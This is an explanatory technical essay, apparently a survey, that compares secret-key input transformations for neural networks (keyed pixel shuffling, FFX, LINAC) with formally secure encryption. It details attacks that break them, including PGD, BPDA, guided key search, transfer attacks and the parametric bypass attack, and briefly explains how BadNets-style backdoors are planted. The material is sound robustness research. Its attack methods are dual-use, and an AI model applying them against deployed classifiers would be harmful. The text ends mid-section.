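# Secret input transformations for protecting neural networks, compared with formally secure encryption

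## Secret input transformations, the attacks they face, and what secure encryption promises

A secret input transformation uses a secret key to change every input to a neural network before the network processes it. A typical one cuts a photograph into small square blocks and rearranges the pixel values inside each block in an order set by the key. The method is public, and only the key $k$ is secret. If $f$ is the network, $x$ the input and $T_k$ the transformation, the protected system computes $f(T_k(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. The owner usually also trains $f$ on transformed inputs, because a network trained only on ordinary photographs does badly on scrambled ones.

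The designers of these schemes borrow freely from cryptography. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, call the family "perceptual encryption" and contrast it with standard ciphers such as AES and RSA. They acknowledge that standard ciphers are the most secure option, but argue that scrambling is practical because it adds no overhead to the machine learning and produces images that an ordinary network can learn from. New schemes keep appearing. *Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (2025) masks data using equations whose results are highly sensitive to the starting value, and *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) applies keyed weights and a keyed reordering to features that a small network extracts from medical images.

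### Three uses of a keyed transformation

One use is to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained network give a wrong answer. The operator keeps the key inside the system, and the attacker sends in ordinary inputs and sees only the answers. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed an early version in which the simplest choice of $T_k$ is a random reordering of the pixels. They imagined each self-driving car carrying its own key. This use does not aim to hide the picture from the network's operator.

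Hiding data is a different job. Here a client sends $T_k(x)$ to a server that runs the network, or a data owner hands a transformed training set to an outside trainer, and the server or trainer is the adversary. Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, illustrate the worry with a smile-detection service: a photograph good enough to show a smile also shows the person's age, race, gender and identity. (Their own remedy adds noise on the client's side and uses no key, but the problem is the same.)

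Owners also use transformations to make a stolen model useless. They train $f$ to work well only on transformed inputs, so a thief who copies the weights without the key gets a network that performs badly.

The transformation uses the same formula in each application, but the attacker sees different parts of it. Taran and colleagues write that an attacker who could observe the transformation's output "can easily discover the key", so they assume that protected servers or chips hide the output. But a client who transforms data to hide it from a server sends that output to the server. A keyed shuffle's success as a defence against adversarial examples is therefore very little evidence that it protects privacy.

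### Adversarial examples and trojans

An attacker who wants an adversarial example solves an optimisation problem. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the size limit written out, it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the alteration. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's output is. The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ caps it.

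A common limit on how much an attacker may change each colour value in an image is 8/255. Digital images store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. Under this limit, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the attacker may raise or lower each one independently, but people hardly notice the result.

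To find a good $\delta$, attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, pulls the image back inside the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

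where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ does the pulling back. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is evidence about a class of attacks, and they say themselves that it does not rule out rare, much worse alterations.

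Researchers report both a network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them within the limit. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker gets the intended wrong output.

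An attacker on a protected system has to maximise $L(\theta, T_k(x+\delta), y)$ but cannot compute the gradient directly without the key. The defence relies entirely on this. When the transformation is a pixel shuffle, shuffling an altered image gives the shuffled image plus the shuffled alteration, and shuffling $\delta$ does not change its largest entry. The protected system therefore has an adversarial example around the original image for every one that $f$ has around the shuffled image, at the same size. The key can make these examples harder to find, but it does not remove any of them.

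A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone adds to a network during training or by editing it, and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the attack to BadNets, which Gu and others published in 2017. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them as a target class. The trained network then assigns any image with the patch to that class but behaves normally otherwise, so tests on clean data don't reveal the trojan.

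Attackers who plant trojans differ in how much they control. One who poisons training data controls some of the examples, but the defender still runs the training. A malicious supplier controls the training code or the finished weights, and can also build the trojan into the network's architecture. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

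A secret key does not obviously help in either situation. If the owner shuffles all training images with one key, a patch in a fixed position becomes the same scattered pattern in every image, and the network can still learn that pattern. A supplier who trains $f$ on transformed inputs needs either the key or the transformed data.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and defences. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights. An attacker may also build adversarial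 examples on a substitute network and try them on the real one, where they often still work.

Designers of keyed schemes justify relying on a secret by citing Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key becomes public. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which proposes building keys into image classifiers so that adversarial examples for one copy fail on another, describes the principle as withstanding enemy capture. The advice is sound because designs leak and an owner can replace a key more easily than a design. But it only covers where to put the secret, so a system can follow it fully and still be trivial to break.

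*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter condition for defences against adversarial examples. A defender should justify keeping anything secret, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states that a convincing threat model assumes the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

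Keyed defences meet these conditions unevenly, and the labels can mislead. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, say they consider white-box attacks "while keeping a secret key". They justify this by arguing that the owner can replace the key by retraining and that nobody can extract it from the model. Taran and colleagues call much the same position grey-box, which seems the better term for an attacker who lacks the key. AprilPyone and Kiya also assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, which rules out the query access that Athalye and colleagues treat as a minimum. A test under that assumption doesn't show how the defence fares against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues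 cite work by Tramèr and others that used them to get past 13 published defences.

### The chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers do not define secure encryption by listing the attacks that a cipher has survived. They define a game and require that no efficient attacker can win it noticeably more often than by guessing. The usual minimum for encrypting many messages under one key is chosen-plaintext security, or IND-CPA. David Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, notes for a university course, sets it out with a challenger, who holds the key, and an attacker:

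1. The challenger draws a key $k$ at random and keeps it secret. A bit $b$, also hidden from the attacker, is either 0 or 1 for the whole game.
2. The attacker picks any two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger encrypts $m_b$ under $k$ and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker may repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, choosing each new pair in the light of earlier replies.
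5. The attacker outputs a guess $b'$.

The attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b'=1 \mid b=1] - \Pr[b'=1 \mid b=0]\right|.$$

The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible, which means it shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the key length. In Goldberg's (2017) version of the game, a coin toss sets $b$, and the attacker wins if $b' = b$. The probability of winning is then ½ plus half the signed difference between the two probabilities above, so an attacker with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 lets the attacker win every time.

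An attacker needs only one query to win this game against a keyed pixel shuffle. The attacker submits an all-black image as $m_0$ and an all-white image as $m_1$. A shuffle only moves values around, and all the values within each image are equal, so either image comes back unchanged. The attacker answers 1 if the returned image is white and 0 if it is black. This answer is always correct, so the advantage is exactly 1.

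The attacker's success does not depend on the number of possible keys. A key can arrange the 48 values in a block of 4 by 4 colour pixels in about $10^{61}$ ways, but the attacker never has to guess which. More elaborate scrambling helps little. Kiya and colleagues describe a scheme that moves and rotates blocks, swaps their colour channels and turns a random half of them into negatives. For an image of 1024 by 768 pixels in 16-by-16 blocks, their formula gives a number of possible keys with more than 15,000 digits, compared with 78 for the longest AES keys. The negatives prevent the black-and-white test from working, since both images come back as a patchwork of black and white. But an attacker can submit black and a uniform grey of value 100 instead. Black yields only the values 0 and 255, and grey yields only 100 and 155, so the attacker wins every time, even if the challenger draws a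 new key for every image.

Kiya and colleagues set chosen-plaintext attacks aside because their schemes do not use public keys, so the user never has to disclose a key. But this is no reason to exclude them, since Wu states the chosen-plaintext game for secret-key ciphers, and the attacker in it never receives the key. The attacker needs only some influence over what the key holder encrypts. E-mailing a picture to someone whose phone scrambles and uploads everything would be enough.

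The game is demanding because it rules out leaks of any kind. *Security against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, explains that if a ciphertext reveals anything about the message, the attacker can pick two messages that differ in that respect and tell which one was encrypted. A shuffled image reveals its average brightness and how often each pixel value occurs. Shuffling also reveals distances between images. Kiya and colleagues prove that two images shuffled with the same key are exactly as far apart as the originals. They present this as a strength because some classical learning methods then work as well on scrambled images as on plain ones.

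Any transformation, not only shuffling, fails chosen-plaintext security if someone without the key can train an ordinary network on transformed data and read its answers. An attacker in the game can submit pairs in which both messages are the same image, and so collect transformed copies of known images whatever the value of $b$. With enough of these, the attacker can train a classifier, submit an aeroplane and a frog as a pair, and use the classifier to identify which one was transformed. Kiya and colleagues report 91.84% accuracy for a network trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 images. If the network recognises both of those classes at that rate, the attacker's advantage is at least 0.83. The argument does not apply to homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on ciphertexts, because the server cannot read the result.

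A transformation $T_k$ that always turns the same input into the same output also reveals when an input repeats, however complex it is. The textbook's attacker first submits the pair $(x, x)$ and then the pair $(x, y)$. Equal replies mean $b = 0$ and different replies mean $b = 1$, so the advantage is 1 against every deterministic scheme. In practice, a server would notice that a hospital had sent the same scan twice. *Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* describes its transformation as deterministic and argues that chaos makes inverting it impractical, but even if that is right, repeated inputs are still detectable. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* claims more narrowly that a curious server cannot match patients by comparing their transformed features, and its main threat model assumes that the server has no labelled pairs from which to train a better matcher.

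Real ciphers avoid the leak with fresh randomness. In the construction that Oregon State University's chapter proves secure, the sender draws a new random string $r$ for each message $m$ and transmits $r$ together with $F(k, r) \oplus m$. Here $F$ is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no efficient attacker can distinguish from a random one, and $\oplus$ flips the bits of $m$ wherever $F(k, r)$ has a 1. The receiver, who knows the key $k$, recomputes $F(k, r)$ and undoes the flips. The same image encrypts differently each time, and the proof shows that an attacker who won the game could also break $F$. However, an ordinary network without the key cannot learn anything useful from the ciphertext either.

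### Confidentiality, integrity and robustness

Confidentiality means that nobody without the key can read the input. Integrity means that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A network is robust if small changes to the input do not change its answer. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others.

The cipher above provides confidentiality but not integrity. An attacker who flips one bit of $F(k,r) \oplus m$ in transit flips the same bit of the decrypted message without learning the message, and the receiver cannot detect the change. Wu therefore defines ciphertext integrity through a separate game, in which the attacker sees many ciphertexts and tries to produce a new one that decrypts without an error. A scheme that is secure in both the confidentiality and integrity games is called authenticated encryption. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key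 can produce but anyone can check. It lets the receiver detect changes to a message but does not hide the message.

Authenticated encryption does not make a network more robust. An attacker with an ordinary user account can compute an adversarial example $x + \delta$ and then encrypt it as the protocol requires. The server verifies and decrypts it, recovering $x + \delta$ exactly, and the network misclassifies it. A sticker that triggers a trojan also reaches the network if it was in front of the camera when the picture was taken.

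"Integrity" means different things in machine learning security and cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" for any attack that forces a model to produce the outputs an attacker wants, including adversarial examples and trojans. To a cryptographer, an adversarial example that arrives exactly as its sender wrote it has integrity. Some methods are provably robust to small enough changes in the input. Randomised smoothing, for instance, achieves this by taking the most common prediction over many noisy copies of the input. These proofs concern the classifier and do not depend on a secret key. Chosen-plaintext security covers only confidentiality. It does not prevent an attacker from tampering with ciphertexts or constrain what the network does with an input after decryption.

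## Keyed pixel shuffling as a defence against adversarial examples

Defenders tried public transformations before they tried secret ones. They compressed each image as a JPEG, reduced the number of colour levels, or rebuilt the picture from patches of clean images, hoping to remove an attacker's small alterations before the image reached the network. Several of these steps involve rounding or choosing from a list, so they have no useful gradient, and an attack that follows the gradient cannot make progress. In 2018 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* presented a simple way around this, and the designers of keyed schemes hoped that a secret key would block that workaround.

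### Approximating the gradient of a public transformation

Write $g$ for the public transformation, so that the protected system computes $f(g(x))$. Software normally finds a gradient in two passes. It runs the input forward through every step to get the loss, then works backwards through the same steps to see how each pixel affected it. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real $g$ on the forward pass and a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. JPEG compression leaves a picture looking much as it did, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the stand-in can be a function that does nothing at all:

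$$\nabla_x L(\theta, g(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

Each gradient computed this way is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors have little effect over a long attack. If the transformation is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over many draws of the transformation.

Guo and others had proposed five such transformations for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The strongest kept accuracy above 60% in their own tests. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0%, and every time made the network give the wrong answer they had chosen. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls their method a popular adaptive attack on defences that clean up images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

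The attacker must be able to run $g$ forward and know a smooth function that resembles it. When Athalye and colleagues replaced $g$ with such a function on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely. A secret shuffle seems to stop the attacker from meeting either requirement, because the attacker cannot compute $T_k(x)$ and the shuffled image does not look like the original.

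However, a shuffle is easy to differentiate because it multiplies the list of pixel values by a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Anyone who knows $P$ can get the exact gradient by computing the gradient at the shuffled image and moving its entries back to their original places. An attacker could do just as well with any other matrix that works like $P$.

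### A secret permutation of every pixel

Taran and colleagues applied one secret permutation to all 784 pixels of small greyscale images. They assume an attacker who knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can see the label that the system gives to any input, but who lacks the key and sees nothing inside the system. They do not list the trained weights among the things the attacker has.

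They wanted a transformation that does not depend on the data, so that nobody could learn it from the training set. They also concluded that an attacker could not train a "bypass", a differentiable function that replaces the transformation, because their attacker never sees the transformation's output. This assumes that a bypass has to be trained on pairs of original and permuted images.

The tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The images were attacked with the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer. On MNIST, the attacks raised the error of ordinary networks from 1% to between 92% and 100%. Networks trained on permuted images had errors of 1.4% to 3% on clean images and 9% to 18% on attacked ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacks raised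 the error of ordinary networks to between 61% and 100%, while networks trained on permuted images had errors of 11% to 12% on clean images and 12% to 28% on attacked ones.

These figures are encouraging, but the tests were weak. None of the attacks took the permutation into account. The Carlini–Wagner attack also stops as soon as an image crosses into the wrong class, and such borderline images often fail to fool other networks, whether or not those networks use a key. The fast gradient sign method, which always changes the image by the full amount allowed, caused more errors in the permuted networks on both datasets. The threat model lets the attacker query the system freely, but Taran and colleagues left attacks that do not use gradients to future work.

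Permuting the whole image also reduces clean accuracy, because convolutional networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and a full permutation scatters those pixels. When AprilPyone and Kiya applied it to colour photographs, clean accuracy was 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet.

### Scrambling inside small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, kept the scrambling local. They shuffled values only within small blocks and reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 91.55% on clean images and 89.66% under attack. Their longer paper, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, adds two variants. All three work in the same way:

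1. Cut the image into blocks of $M$ by $M$ pixels. The authors recommend $M = 4$.
2. Write out the red, green and blue values of each block as one list. A 4-by-4 block gives 48 values.
3. Use the key to seed a random number generator, and draw one secret pattern of the same length as the list.
4. Apply the pattern to every block, and put each block back where it came from.

Every block of every image gets the same shuffling pattern, so the network can learn to work with it, and the coarse layout of the image survives.

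In pixel shuffling, the pattern is a new order for the 48 values. In bit flipping, it is a list of 24 zeros and 24 ones, and each value $v$ matched with a one becomes $255 - v$, as in a photographic negative. The FFX variant uses the same kind of list but encrypts the values matched with a one. FFX is a method of format-preserving encryption, whose output has the same format as its input. Here it uses a password to turn one number of up to three digits into another. The result can be anything from 0 to 999, so the scheme then rescales all values to run from 0 to 1.

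The main results came from FFX with 4-by-4 blocks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.30% on clean images and 91.48% under PGD with a limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, the figures were 72.18% and 71.43%. Unprotected networks reached 95.45% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.70% on clean ImageNet images, so the defence appeared to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. For comparison, a fast version of adversarial training, in which the owner trains the network on adversarial examples, reached 46.44% on CIFAR-10 under the same attack.

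But the two attackers had different information. PGD had the true gradient when attacking the adversarially trained network. When attacking the keyed network, it had the weights and the algorithm but used a key that the attacker had made up. The figure of 91.48% therefore measures how well alterations designed for $f(T_{k'}(x))$, with a wrong key $k'$, work on $f(T_k(x))$. It does not estimate how the system does against the worst alteration within the limit.

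### What the cipher contributes

With a fixed password, FFX acts as a fixed substitution table on pixel values, like the one for letters in a newspaper cryptogram. If 137 becomes 802 in one encrypted position, it becomes 802 in every encrypted position of every image. The paper mentions in passing that the 256 possible values are encrypted once and the results are then looked up.

FFX encrypts one pixel value at a time, always with the same password, so it amounts to a table with 256 entries. A good cipher guarantees that nobody can predict this table without the password, but it does not hide which pixels were equal, so a patch of even sky becomes an evenly repeating pattern. Half of the values are not encrypted at all. An attacker who could get four chosen CIFAR-10-sized images transformed, and see the results, could recover the whole table. Each image has 64 blocks, so the attacker can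 cover all 256 values in four images by filling each block with a different value. In each transformed block, 24 positions keep the original value and the other 24 hold the encrypted value, which also reveals the secret list of zeros and ones. Replacing FFX with a stronger cipher would not help, because any cipher used this way is still a table with 256 entries.

The defence assumes that attackers never see transformed images, so this leak does not by itself produce adversarial examples. But it means that the cipher's security adds almost nothing to the system's. AprilPyone and Kiya say that the password does not matter and that an attacker may assume any password. Their key count for FFX includes only the lists of zeros and ones.

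The table also destroys the order of the values. Shades 100 and 101 are almost identical, but their encrypted versions may be far apart, so the gradient with respect to an encrypted value means little. The results for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels suggest that this matters. PGD with made-up keys succeeded on 98.98% of images against bit flipping and on 1.60% against FFX. Both variants hide the same kind of list, so the secrecy of the list can't explain the difference. FFX may resist PGD partly for the same reason JPEG compression once did. An attacker could test this with a smooth stand-in for the table, but the paper's adaptive attacks do not include one.

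### Counting keys and searching for them

The number of ways to shuffle the 48 values of a 4-by-4 colour block is

$$48! = 48 \times 47 \times \dots \times 1 \approx 1.24 \times 10^{61} \approx 2^{203}.$$

Nobody can try that many. The 128-bit version of AES has only $2^{128}$ keys. The block size matters a great deal, though: a 2-by-2 block holds 12 values, and $12!$ is about 479 million, which a computer can search. The random number generator can also lower the count. If the software seeds it with a 64-bit number, at most $2^{64}$ of the possible orders can ever occur. For bit flipping and FFX, the number of lists with 24 ones among 48 places is

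$$\binom{48}{24} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{13} \approx 2^{45}.$$

AprilPyone and Kiya attacked their own schemes in several ways. They tried random keys, with up to 20,000 queries for each attack, and averaged the gradient over 30 made-up keys. They also trained a substitute network with a key of their own and tried its adversarial examples on the protected one. Another attack was a guided search that starts from a random pattern and swaps two entries at a time, keeping a swap if the stolen network then classifies more of a batch of 128 images correctly. After ten rounds, the attacker runs PGD with the resulting pattern. The last three columns below give attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 4-by-4 blocks.

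| Variant | Possible patterns | Guided search | Average over 30 keys | Substitute network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | about $2^{203}$ | 3.70% | 1.70% | 5.07% |
| Bit flipping | about $2^{45}$ | 77.76% | 1.58% | 1.49% |
| FFX | about $2^{45}$, plus the password | 3.27% | 5.24% | 6.41% |

The guided search broke bit flipping. A list of 48 entries has 1,128 pairs, so ten rounds involve at most 11,280 trials, compared with 32 trillion possible lists. The search works because a partly correct list gives partly correct answers, which lets the attacker tell when a guess is getting closer. With a sound cipher such as AES, a key with one wrong bit decrypts a message to nonsense, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was close.

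With 16-by-16 blocks, the number of bit-flipping patterns rises to about $2^{763}$, yet PGD with made-up keys succeeded on nearly 99% of images in this setting without any key search.

After bit flipping was broken, AprilPyone and Kiya replied that the attacker needs the weights and that success against one model doesn't carry over to another with a different key. They took the low figures for shuffling and FFX as evidence of resistance. But the guided search was a weak test of shuffling, because it changes two entries at a time and scores each change by how many of 128 images are classified correctly. Many small improvements would not show up in that score.

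### The parametric bypass attack

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a much better way to use the same stolen information. They developed the attack while testing their own keyed defence, LINAC, which the attack weakened but did not break. They made the same assumptions about the attacker as AprilPyone and Kiya: the attacker knows the algorithm and the architecture, and has the labelled training images and the trained weights $\hat\theta$, but not the key.

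The owner originally found those weights by minimising the average loss over transformed training images:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[ L(\theta, T_k(x), y) \right].$$

The attacker now freezes $\hat\theta$ and puts a differentiable function $h_\psi$, with adjustable numbers $\psi$, in the place of the unknown $T_k$. Training adjusts only $\psi$, on the ordinary classification loss:

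$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[ L(\hat\theta, h_\psi(x), y) \right].$$

The secret transformation does not appear in this second formula. Taran and colleagues had expected a bypass to learn from examples of the transformation's output, which this attacker does not have. But the stolen network contains information about the key, because it classifies images well only when they are in a form it was trained on. A low loss therefore means that $h_\psi$ is producing images in such a form. The labels provide the correct answers, and the gradient through the frozen weights shows how to change $h_\psi$ to get them.

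After this training, the attacker solves the usual problem with the substitute in place,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\hat\theta, h_{\psi^*}(x + \delta), y),$$

and submits $x + \delta$ to the real system. The attacker can compute every part of this expression, so PGD runs normally. Rusu and colleagues call the method parametric bypass approximation. It uses a stand-in on both the forward and the backward pass, which had worked badly for Athalye and colleagues. The difference is that the attacker has fitted this stand-in to the very network under attack.

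Against pixel shuffling, Rusu and colleagues used a single linear layer as the substitute, the same for every block, and initialised it to the identity, which changes nothing. For a block of 48 values, this layer is a 48-by-48 matrix $W$. The real shuffle $P$ is one possible value of $W$, and the loss is low at $W = P$ because the network then receives the kind of input it was trained on. An attacker who considered only permutations would have to jump from one to another. But $W$ can also be any of the infinitely many matrices between them, and the loss changes gradually from one to the next, so gradient descent can adjust all 2,304 entries at once. The attacker therefore does not have to search through the $48!$ possible permutations. $W$ does not have to equal $P$ either, as long as its effect is close enough that alterations computed through $W$ also fool the real system.

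### How far accuracy fell

Rusu and colleagues trained their own copy of the block-shuffling defence on CIFAR-10, using 4-by-4 blocks and a larger network than the original. It classified 96.98% of clean images correctly. The bypass attack reduced its robust accuracy to 0% without finding the key.

They tested two limits on how much an attacker could alter an image. The first was the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each value. The second, the L2 limit, capped the overall size of the alteration, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, at 0.5, which allows a change of a little over 2/255 per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 values of the image. An image counted as robust only if it survived four attack methods, including one that uses no gradients.

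Before the bypass attack, the strongest valid attacks were transfer attacks, which use alterations computed on another network. The table gives the robust accuracy after each.

| Where the attacker computed the alterations | Needs the protected network's weights | Limit of 8/255 | L2 limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | No | 60.65% | 90.41% |
| A network adversarially trained for the 8/255 limit | No | 30.61% | 85.29% |
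| A network adversarially trained for the L2 limit | No | 21.17% | 69.00% |
| The stolen network with a bypass | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Under the L2 limit, about 69% of test images had seemed safe until the bypass attack reduced the figure to zero. Rusu and colleagues describe this attack as the only known valid one that succeeds completely against this defence.

AprilPyone and Kiya had reported about 90% accuracy for shuffling under the 8/255 limit. A later transfer attack reduced this to 21.17% by computing alterations on a suitable public network, without the key, the weights or any knowledge of the defence. That result combined four attack methods, but the best single one still reduced accuracy to 27.72%. AprilPyone and Kiya's own transfer test had used a substitute trained on images shuffled with another key, which was a poor source for the attack. The two groups trained different networks,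 so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Which attackers the break covers

The bypass attack refutes the claim that block-wise pixel shuffling is safe against an attacker who has everything except the key, the threat model AprilPyone and Kiya called white-box. The key may still be impossible to extract, but the attacker doesn't need it.

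The attack requires the weights, so it does not directly refute the grey-box claim of Taran and colleagues, whose attacker lacks them. It also requires labelled images like those the owner trained on. Rusu and colleagues used the actual training set and did not test how well the attack works with fewer or different images. A private training set, such as a hospital's scans, would be harder to obtain than a public one.

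They also demonstrated the full break only on shuffling. The designers had already broken bit flipping with the same stolen information, but a linear layer cannot imitate FFX, whose substitution table sends neighbouring shades to distant numbers. An attacker could instead give the substitute 256 adjustable table entries, or try to alter only the 24 values in each block that FFX leaves unchanged. Either approach might fail, and until someone tries them, the 91.48% reported for FFX is neither refuted nor well supported.

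Hiding the weights does not protect against an attacker who can query the system. AprilPyone and Kiya describe two ways to deploy their scheme. In one, users supply the key, so an attacker's queries use the wrong key. In the other, which they suggest for self-driving cars, the provider stores the key and applies it to every input, so an attacker sees answers computed under the correct key. From the outside, this second system is an ordinary classifier with as many adversarial examples as the network inside it, and attacks that use only outputs do not require knowledge of the shuffle. The paper's black-box tests all used the attacker's own key, so they do not cover this case.

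### The designers' reply

The designers acknowledge in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier defence, citing Rusu and colleagues. (MaungMaung signed the earlier papers as AprilPyone.) In response, they keep more of the system secret. They start from a public network trained on ImageNet and retrain only two parts on shuffled images. These are the patch embedding, which is the first layer and turns each small patch of the image into a list of features, and the final layer, which picks the class. The attacker may know the rest of the network, but not the weights of these two layers or the key.

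This takes away something the bypass attack needs, but it also means the shuffle adds very little protection. The blocks and the patches are both 7 by 7 pixels, and the first layer multiplies each patch $x$ by a matrix $E$. If the matrix $P$ represents the shuffle, the result is $E(Px) = (EP)x$, so the protected network is equivalent to an ordinary network that takes unshuffled images and has $EP$ as its first layer. An attacker who obtained $EP$ would never need the key. The protection therefore comes from the secrecy of the retrained weights, and retraining on shuffled images amounts to scrambling the first layer before retraining it on normal images.

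In tests on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, the defended network kept 64.74% accuracy against alterations computed on the public network, and 70.65% against those computed on a copy retrained with a guessed key. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.98%, compared with 80.15% for the public network. An optional version holds five secret sets of layers and picks one at random for each query. An attacker who prepared five sets of their own and averaged over them succeeded on 14.77% of images. MaungMaung and colleagues did not try the bypass attack, and they say the defence needs further evaluation against adaptive attacks.

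*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), a second paper two months later, uses the key for a different purpose. Each phone or car gets its own key and its own retrained network. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya argue that if someone reverse-engineers one device, adversarial examples for it should not work on the others. This aim is more modest than protecting a network whose weights have leaked, and more sensible for a secret stored on every device. They also acknowledge that comparing keyed networks directly with adversarially trained ones is unfair, because the owners of the latter keep nothing from the attacker.

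The results depended heavily on how they retrained the network. When they updated all the weights, accuracy stayed between 79% and 82% against attackers who retrained their own copies with guessed keys. They also tried LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. With LoRA and 4-by-4 blocks, the same attack cut accuracy from 81.12% to 51.56%. With 16-by-16 blocks, which have far more possible keys, accuracy fell from 79.71% to 0.73%, although the attacker had the wrong key and had never seen the protected weights. The authors suspect that LoRA did not fully adapt the first layer to the shuffle. They did not test alterations computed on adversarially trained networks in either of the 2023 papers, although that transfer attack had done the most damage to the original scheme.

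## LINAC and ensembles of keyed models

The bypass attack works on block-wise pixel shuffling because a single linear layer can imitate a shuffle. Researchers have tried two ways of making keyed defences harder to attack. Rusu and colleagues, who devised the bypass, built a transformation that a linear layer imitates badly. Other groups kept simple transformations but trained several networks, each with its own key, and combined their predictions.

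### Replacing pixels with a small network's activations

LINAC stands for Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding. Rusu and colleagues noted that attacks on earlier transformations usually relied on running the transformation, or on treating it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. They wanted a transformation that allowed neither. LINAC processes each image separately:

1. The key, a secret 64-bit number, seeds a random number generator, which sets the starting weights of a small network.
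2. The system trains this network on the one image. The network receives a pixel's position and has to output the pixel's colour.
3. Training stops after ten passes through the pixels, in an order that also depends on the key. By then the network reproduces the picture only roughly.
4. The system feeds in each position again and records the activations (intermediate values) of the 256 units in the middle layer. These 256 numbers replace the pixel's red, green and blue values.

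Training reduces the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, x) = \sum_{i,j} \left\| \Phi_\phi(p_{i,j}) - x(p_{i,j}) \right\|_2^2,$$

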